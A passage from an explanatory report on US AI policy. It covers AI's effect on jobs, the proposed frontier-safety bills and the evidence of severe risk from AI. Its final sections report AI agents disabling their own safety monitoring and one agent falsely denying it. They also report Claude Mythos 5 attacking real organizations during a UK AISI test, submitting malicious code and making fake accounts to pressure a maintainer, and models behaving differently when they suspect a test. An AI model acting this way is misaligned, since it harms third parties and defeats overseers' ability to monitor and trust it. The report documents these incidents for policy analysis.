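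This method can detect a large shift in the occupational mix but would miss a smaller loss of jobs. About 160 million people work in the United States, so one percentage point of the mix is 1.6 million workers. Goldman's 208,000 layoffs would be about 0.13 points. The losses among young workers would also be hard to detect. If two million people aged 22 to 25 would otherwise hold jobs in the most exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would be 380,000 jobs, or about 0.24 points. The Yale and Stanford findings can therefore both be true.

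Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas took an intermediate view in early 2026. They found that young people's employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because fewer newcomers were finding jobs there rather than because layoffs had risen. The effect on total unemployment was small. They also found that employment in computer systems design had fallen by about 5% since ChatGPT's release, while pay in the industry had grown faster than the national average. One explanation is that AI can replace a beginner's textbook knowledge but makes experienced workers more productive.

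### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how many jobs AI has displaced depend heavily on what researchers count. Because of AI, the insurance company from the discussion of the jobs bills laid off 300 people, left 500 vacated jobs unfilled and canceled 200 new entry-level positions. The table shows what each method would record.

| Estimate | Data | Treatment of the insurer's 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
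| Goldman's layoff count | Company announcements | 300 if the insurer names AI; otherwise none |
| Burning Glass shortfall | White-collar employment against its 2005–2019 path | All 1,000, mixed with jobs lost for other reasons |
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* | ADP payroll records | Jobs that 22- to 25-year-olds would have held, relative to less exposed jobs at the company |
| Yale Budget Lab | Household survey of occupations | Too few to detect |
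| Unemployment rate | Household survey of people seeking work | Only people who are looking for a job and have not found one |

In June 2026, Goldman's economists used a model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, twice the average number of announced layoffs. Even if AI had caused losses at that rate in every month from May 2023 through October 2026, the total would be about 460,000, less than a third of the Burning Glass shortfall. The estimate depends on separating AI's effect from other influences on those industries, so it could be far too high or too low. Still, a loss of a few hundred thousand jobs fits most of the evidence better than either a negligible loss or a loss of 1.5 million.

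Job losses from AI may be spreading. In August, Goldman found them limited to "a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October it saw effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Goldman also finds that industries using more AI tend to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. Industries differ in many other ways, so this pattern alone does not prove that AI is the cause.

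### Jobs, output and pay in the whole economy

According to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment still fell to 4%. In October, employers laid off about 1% of all workers, close to a historic low, but the hiring rate was only 3.4%. Workers are mostly keeping their jobs, but unemployed people have fewer chances to find work.

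These figures rule out mass displacement so far, but not a loss of several hundred thousand jobs. Another 460,000 people out of work and looking for a job would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, and it often moves that much within a year for other reasons. The rate also excludes people who aren't looking for work, such as a graduate who stays in school because no one is hiring.

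Productivity, or output per hour of work, should rise if companies produce as much with fewer people. But even if AI had replaced all 1.5 million missing white-collar workers with no loss of output, productivity would be only about 1% higher after several years, which would be hard to detect. Wilkins notes that evidence of productivity gains from AI at work is still scarce. Automation could also lower the share of national income that goes to workers by shifting income from wages to profits. But this share began to fall around 2000, long before companies used chatbots, so a decline is not clear evidence that AI has displaced workers.

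AI has also created jobs, most visibly in construction. Goldman estimates that since 2022, construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the broader construction trend, up from 212,000 in an earlier edition of its tracker that Fortune reported on in June. In November, specialty trade contractors working on commercial buildings added 8,800 jobs while total employment fell.

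Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from the 319,000 construction jobs would not give AI's net effect on employment. The layoff count omits people whom companies would have hired if not for AI, and many of the construction workers would have built something else if there had been no data centers. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and few of them suit people laid off from jobs such as graphic design.

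### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of displacement are much larger than anything researchers have measured. In June 2026 Goldman raised its estimate of how many US jobs AI could displace to about 15 million, or over 9%, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Spread over ten years, that would be 125,000 jobs a month, 25 times the monthly average of layoffs that companies have blamed on AI so far.

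Displaced workers can find other jobs, so 15 million lost jobs would not mean 15 million more people unemployed. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm McKinsey estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million US workers may have to leave declining occupations. The number could range from 6 million to 16 million, depending mainly on how fast companies automate. They think the economy could still create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of the 11 million workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Hawley has cited a far more pessimistic projection that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. In today's labor force, that would mean roughly 17 million to 34 million people out of work, compared with about 7 million now.

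Earlier forecasts of this kind give reason for doubt. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. By the end of 2019, unemployment had fallen to 3.5%. Executives have also overestimated how soon AI would shrink their workforces. In a McKinsey survey taken about a year ago, 32% of respondents expected this to happen within 12 months. In this year's survey, 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*).

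AI use, by contrast, is growing faster than businesses expected. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 25.0% of US workplaces now use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than they had predicted six months earlier. Companies may need time to reorganize their work after adopting AI, so some of its effect on jobs may not have happened yet.

Past data may also be a poor guide to the future because AI is improving quickly. Most of the employment studies cover years in which chatbots mainly helped with short tasks, while the models of late 2026 can complete much longer ones unaided. Employment in an occupation could hold steady for years while AI improves, then fall quickly. Suppose AI does half of a programmer's work, so that each programmer can produce twice as much. The number of programming jobs will stay the same if lower prices lead customers to want twice as much software. If AI does 90%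 of the work, demand has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed, and if AI does 99%, it has to grow a hundredfold. Once AI can do the entire job more cheaply than a person, no increase in demand will keep programmers employed.

Job losses could also come suddenly in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs finds companies have usually saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the low layoff rate of 2026 is a poor guide to how many jobs AI will eventually displace. A recession would also cause many layoffs unrelated to AI, making it even harder to tell which ones AI caused. The quarterly reports that Hawley and Warner have proposed would help most if companies began filing them before a recession.

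## What would the safety bills require of the companies building the most capable models?

The safety bills are mainly meant to prevent disasters that have not happened, whereas the child-protection and jobs bills respond to harm that families and workers already report. Sponsors of the safety bills therefore had to decide how much power to give the government to address a risk. The options range from promises that companies can drop at will to an outright congressional ban on some kinds of AI.

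### Promises without penalties

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say "Super Intelligence"...* (November 2026).

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before it is clear what the auditors should check.

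A company would not break any law by missing these dates. The FTC might treat a broken public promise as consumer deception, but that remedy would be slow and uncertain.

Government review of some models before release, under Executive Order 14409, is also voluntary. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators objected to how the administration was handling new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They called its oversight unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

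House Speaker Mike Johnson prefers to rely on the companies. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said of AI developers, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). But a company that delays a model to fix a fault may lose customers to a rival that does not, whereas a legal requirement would hold back both. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

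### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit such risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

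Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. But the law makes the framework enforceable, which lets employees and prosecutors check the company's conduct against it.

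New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Trahan (2026) writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Illinois has gone further with the first state law to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers, and that California will soon certify independent evaluators. None of these three laws lets a state stop a company from releasing a model.

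### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want to set similar rules for the whole country. In June 2026 they released a draft that also covered workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

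| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report every three months on risks from internal use |
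| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed evaluator judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. A company that breaks these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

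The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as California's, 50 people or $1 billion. The harm must come from a model that helps someone make or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Companies must report incidents including theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

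The bill treats a model's safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass if an evaluator put the chance of it causing a $100 billion disaster at 1%, because the expected loss would be $1 billion. It would fail if the evaluator put the chance at 30%, which would raise the expected loss to $30 billion. No one can yet measure such a chance reliably, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

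#### Who writes the rules?

Critics of this approach fear that companies will write the rules that govern them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. It would also choose and pay its evaluator, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

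Companies also try to influence the laws. OpenAI has published a plan for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan gives far more detail on preempting state laws than on the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies.

The bill addresses part of this criticism. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and bar evaluators that are not independent of the industry. It could also revoke the license of an evaluator that approved models with inadequate safeguards. Immunity also has a practical purpose, since few firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster. Still, an evaluator that could lose its largest client has a reason to be lenient. The government could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators to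 companies and paying the evaluators from a common fee, but the bill provides for neither.

#### Small developers and open models

The computing threshold exempts most small companies from the paperwork and fines that some fear would drive them out. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million if a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second costs $2 an hour.

A small company that modifies someone else's model is less clearly exempt, because the bill counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes. A startup that slightly alters a large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer. It would then have to report on its model and any incidents, and would face the same maximum daily fine as Google. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing that each company uses itself.

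The two higher tiers have a different gap, because they require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If researchers found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the bill might not cover that model until Congress changed the law.

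#### Could the government do the job?

A new under secretary of commerce would run the system. This official would have 180 days from enactment to write rules for frameworks, licenses and model changes, and to set up confidential channels for incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists these duties and argues that the bill does little to build an office that could carry them out. The bill lets the department charge fees, but only to cover the cost of registration.

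Licensed evaluators are meant to supply the missing expertise, though officials would still need to know enough to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. The system would also start slowly, because the largest companies would have up to a year to hire an evaluator after the department licensed the first available one. If the department took 180 days to write its rules, the hiring deadline could fall 18 months after enactment, and companies could release several new models before then.

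### Testing before release

Three Senate bills would involve the government before the public can use a model. Warner sponsored two of them. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act*, introduced in July, would require 21 days of access for the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal agency that gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act* would create an AI Safety Board and require 45 days of access. Warner and Schatz introduced it on September 24 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*), and Cruz blocked it five days later.

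The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require a company to give the NSA's AI Security Center everything needed to run a frontier model, including its weights. The company would also have to enter the model in a public registry before releasing it. Operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could test the model's effects on their own systems before its release, giving them time to fix weaknesses it could exploit.

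The NSA could not stop a release, however. It would share guidance on the threats it found, and companies would decide whether to follow it. The law firm King & Spalding describes this in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

A company that skips the checkpoint faces a penalty of at least $100,000 a day, but the attorney general must first give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over for testing. A company could therefore release a model without notice, wait for the government to object, comply within the seven days and owe nothing. If the model had open weights, withdrawing it would not remove the copies people had already made.

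This bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than the computing used to train it. It covers any model that performs well, or could perform well after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. That would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing. It could also cover a small developer's open-weight model if others could modify it to be dangerous. A company might not know whether its model was covered until a new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology had developed tests for this.

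The third bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would estimate the likelihood of events such as loss of control, a foreign adversary using a model as a weapon, and "scheming behavior", in which an AI hides its aims from the people overseeing it. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

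The bill's tests would give Congress evidence for a stricter system later, although the bill does not set a score that a model must reach. Choosing the Energy Department partly eases the concern about weak government expertise, because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and already handle secret research. The NSA has similar strengths in hacking and computer security. Neither agency has much experience with deceptive AI, and both would have to compete with AI companies for people who have it.

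A test before release also misses what happens earlier and later. A company may use a new model internally for months before selling it, and according to the ARI letter, companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Warner's July bill does not require NSA access until three weeks before release. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, though mostly through reports that companies and evaluators write.

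After release, customers may connect a model to new tools, and the company may update it. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would address these changes through continuous independent testing, one of six points in a plan that also includes mandatory safety standards (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

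### Power to block or pause a model

Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, negotiated the September 2026 draft that would let the government block unsafe models. They have not published the text, so accounts of its terms come from aides and lobbyists. According to Stan, the draft's duty of care would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court.

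The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Congress would not have to choose the right technical test, and the duty can still apply as the technology changes. But a company cannot be sure it has complied until an official or a judge agrees.

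The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any deal to make developers work with government experts. AI companies and advocacy groups both commented on the draft, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Because the draft was unpublished, it is hard for the public to judge whether companies shaped the terms. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

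The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The secretary could follow it with a final order lasting 90 days, and renew that order as often as the facts justified. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

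The bill defines "imminent" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A secretary could therefore argue that a model meets this definition if it poses such a chance today, even if no disaster is close. Courts might read the phrase more narrowly, but a company could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order, except to raise constitutional claims.

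This creates a danger of political abuse, because a secretary could suspend a model for six weeks after its developer offended the president. The bill provides some protection by requiring the secretary to notify Congress within three days and to give the company a hearing if it asks for one in time. It also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies a defined procedure in place of the unpredictable oversight that Warner and his colleagues criticized.

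Trahan now wants to strengthen the bill. In her December 1 essay, she proposes that independent evaluators work inside the largest companies and that developers report near misses as well as incidents. The government could also order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. Officials could act on poor safeguards without arguing that a disaster was imminent. This version would require more government expertise than the original, because officials would need to understand the safeguards well enough to choose the right correction.

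### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. It would also outlaw systems with any of several listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

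The libertarian magazine Reason argues that the bill is too broad because its ban would cover AI systems people already use (*Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, November 2026).

This problem is hard to avoid in any ban meant to work in time. If Congress outlawed only superintelligence itself, a company might not know it had broken the law until it had built it. Lawmakers therefore have to ban systems that show earlier warning signs, and some of these signs also appear in useful products. For example, the ability to write and improve software could help an AI build a more powerful successor, but programmers already pay for that ability.

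Supporters of the ban might accept this result, because the bill would pause advanced development anyway. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. That ban would not affect most current products. Lawmakers would still have to define how much of the development work people must do, since AI developers already use their models to write code for the next ones.

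### One release under each proposal

Suppose a California company earned $8 billion last year and has spent $20 billion on AI development over three years. It has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, has used it internally since February, and wants to start selling it on June 1, 2027. The model is capable enough to fall under Warner's bills. The table assumes that each measure is fully in force by that date.

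| Measure | Before June 1 | On June 1 and afterward |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Safety team and outside auditor in place since December | Nothing further |
| California and New York laws | Safety framework published | Report on the model published; incidents reported within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Illinois law | Yearly independent audit | Another audit the next year |
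| FRONTIER Act | Registration, framework and yearly audit; evaluator's reports every six months | Report on the model published; incidents reported within 72 hours; sales stop if the commerce secretary orders it |
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA receives the model by May 11; company registers it | Sales begin, whatever the NSA advises |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Government access begins by April 17 | Sales begin after the access period |
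| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Company joins Energy Department testing, which has no fixed length | Sales begin if the company has met the program's requirements |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Company shows reasonable precautions if asked | Sales begin unless the government blocks them |
| Trahan's planned update | Evaluators work inside the company; near misses reported | Sales continue unless the government orders a correction or a pause |
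| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development stops | No sales if the model has a banned trait |

If the company planned ahead, it could meet the disclosure rules without moving its date. It could also comply with Warner's July bill without a delay if the model were finished by May 11. If engineers were still changing the model in late May, the company would have to decide whether it was still the same model the NSA had received. The bill does not specify how much a model can change before the 21 days start again.

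The power to stop sales matters more to a company this size than the fines. The company's revenue is about $22 million a day, so Warner's minimum fine of $100,000 is less than half a percent of a day's revenue, and Hawley's minimum of $1 million is about 5%. Courts could impose more under either bill, but a company expecting large profits from an early release might accept the minimum. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day and possible prison terms, would be much harder to ignore.

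### Would the rules help China?

The most common argument against strict rules is that they would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, allowing China to catch up and gain the military and economic advantages of the best AI. Johnson opposes a moratorium for this reason, warning that "we will lose our edge to China". Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that the United States is not treating the race as seriously as China is. He wants the government to invest more in competitiveness.

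The China argument is stronger the longer a rule would delay American companies. Disclosure rules take some staff time but hardly delay a model. Trahan considers the argument "debunked" because California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January and the state still has many of the world's top AI companies. Her example supports rules like California's, but it doesn't show what would happen under a law that delays or blocks releases, because SB 53 does neither.

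Testing before release could cause a real but limited delay. If the United States led by six months, a 45-day wait would cut its lead in publicly available models by a quarter. The loss would not grow with each new model, because a company can train the next one while officials test the last. The company could also keep using the model in its own research during the wait. Since 2023, China has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the state, although these checks deal largely with political content.

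Some safety rules could even protect the American lead in AI. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the results of years of research at once. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they secure their weights. But bills that require companies to hand their weights to a federal agency would give foreign spies another target. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington security policy think tank CSIS, argues that federal rules could increase trust in American technology abroad. That trust would give foreign customers less reason to choose Chinese models.

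An order to stop development could be a much heavier burden. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order could halt work on a model for 135 days, which is most of a six-month lead. But only the company that received the order would lose that time, and its American rivals could continue. If the danger was real, an accident might also set the industry back further than the order would. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens.

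The argument about competition with China is strongest against a pause or a ban, which would hold back every American developer. A ban in the United States alone would not stop a Chinese laboratory from building superintelligence. Supporters of a ban therefore need either an agreement with China that both sides can verify, or a convincing case that superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, so that reaching it first would not be an advantage. If people could control it, a country that gave it up alone would be taking a very large risk.

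## What evidence is there of severe risk from the most capable models?

No AI model has yet caused a disaster on the scale that sponsors of the safety bills want to prevent, so the evidence of severe risk is indirect. Researchers have measured how fast models are improving. Companies and a British government institute have reported cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked real organizations without being told to. Forecasts of catastrophe extrapolate from these findings to systems that do not exist yet.

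### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and publishes a widely cited measure of their progress called the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then had models attempt them. A model with a time horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take a different amount of time.

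The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so if the trend continued, models in late 2027 would have an even chance of completing work that takes a person nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

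The growth rate is more certain than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure for the best models could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

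Equal jumps on METR's chart do not always represent equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some early progress look more impressive than it was, but does not explain the recent growth, which is all above 30 minutes.

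A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Models do worse when success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

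Studies of real work also suggest caution. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their companies (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam tested a projection from other benchmarks rather than METR's own results, but the gap is too large to assume that a 27-hour horizon applies to an ordinary job.

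Some dangerous abilities are easy to check, however. An attack on a computer system either gains access or fails, so developers can train models for it much as they do for programming. The time horizon may therefore be a better guide to how well models can hack than to how well they can run a business.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps build better AI, progress could speed up more than past trends suggest. The most detailed public evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data for about 11 weeks and let them interview its staff.

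METR measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

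Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The trend could also combine a single jump with a smaller lasting increase in the growth rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong writer fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Growth at that rate would still be a large acceleration, but Anthropic could not repeat the jump every year just by using AI in its research.

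Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." With this material removed, outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but not the main reasons for thinking that AI caused it.

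METR accepted no payment for the work, and Anthropic let it state its main conclusions freely. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Congress could resolve some of the uncertainty by obtaining the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

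A small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), supports the idea that better models speed up research. Participants were randomly assigned a newer or an older Claude model and had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. The group with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result. This is good evidence about one well-defined task, but most AI research also involves choosing what to work on.

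Existing models can pose a low risk of catastrophe even when AI is progressing rapidly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

### What have AI agents already done?

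Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. The count is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and runs a vast number of tasks. A company will also find more problems if it looks harder for them.

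One of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The delay matters as much as the damage because a government cannot contain a breach or warn the public until someone reports it.

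On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which its agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Even if the agents were only trying too hard to finish their work, weakening the monitoring matters because companies rely on it to catch worse behavior.

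#### The British test

The best-documented incident happened during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had models try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

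AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with one in 79 for all the other models combined.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A successful attack like this could be serious because many companies may install the same software.

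The test conditions were unusual. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organizations, and AISI said its tests did not reflect the model's commercial use. But some customers and criminals also run models with weak safeguards, so these conditions have some real-world relevance.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested a natural defense of the model, that it thought everything was part of the simulation. They recreated the situation without real targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it attacked were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently. Anthropic itself called the conduct in the original test "a severe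 form of dishonesty".

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated test, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the decline in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behavior from tests of their ability. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can score well on any safety test and still be dangerous.

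#### Other cases, and how rare they are

Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems. In each case, the company or its testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but human error had left it connected. The models continued their attacks on systems that turned out to be real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

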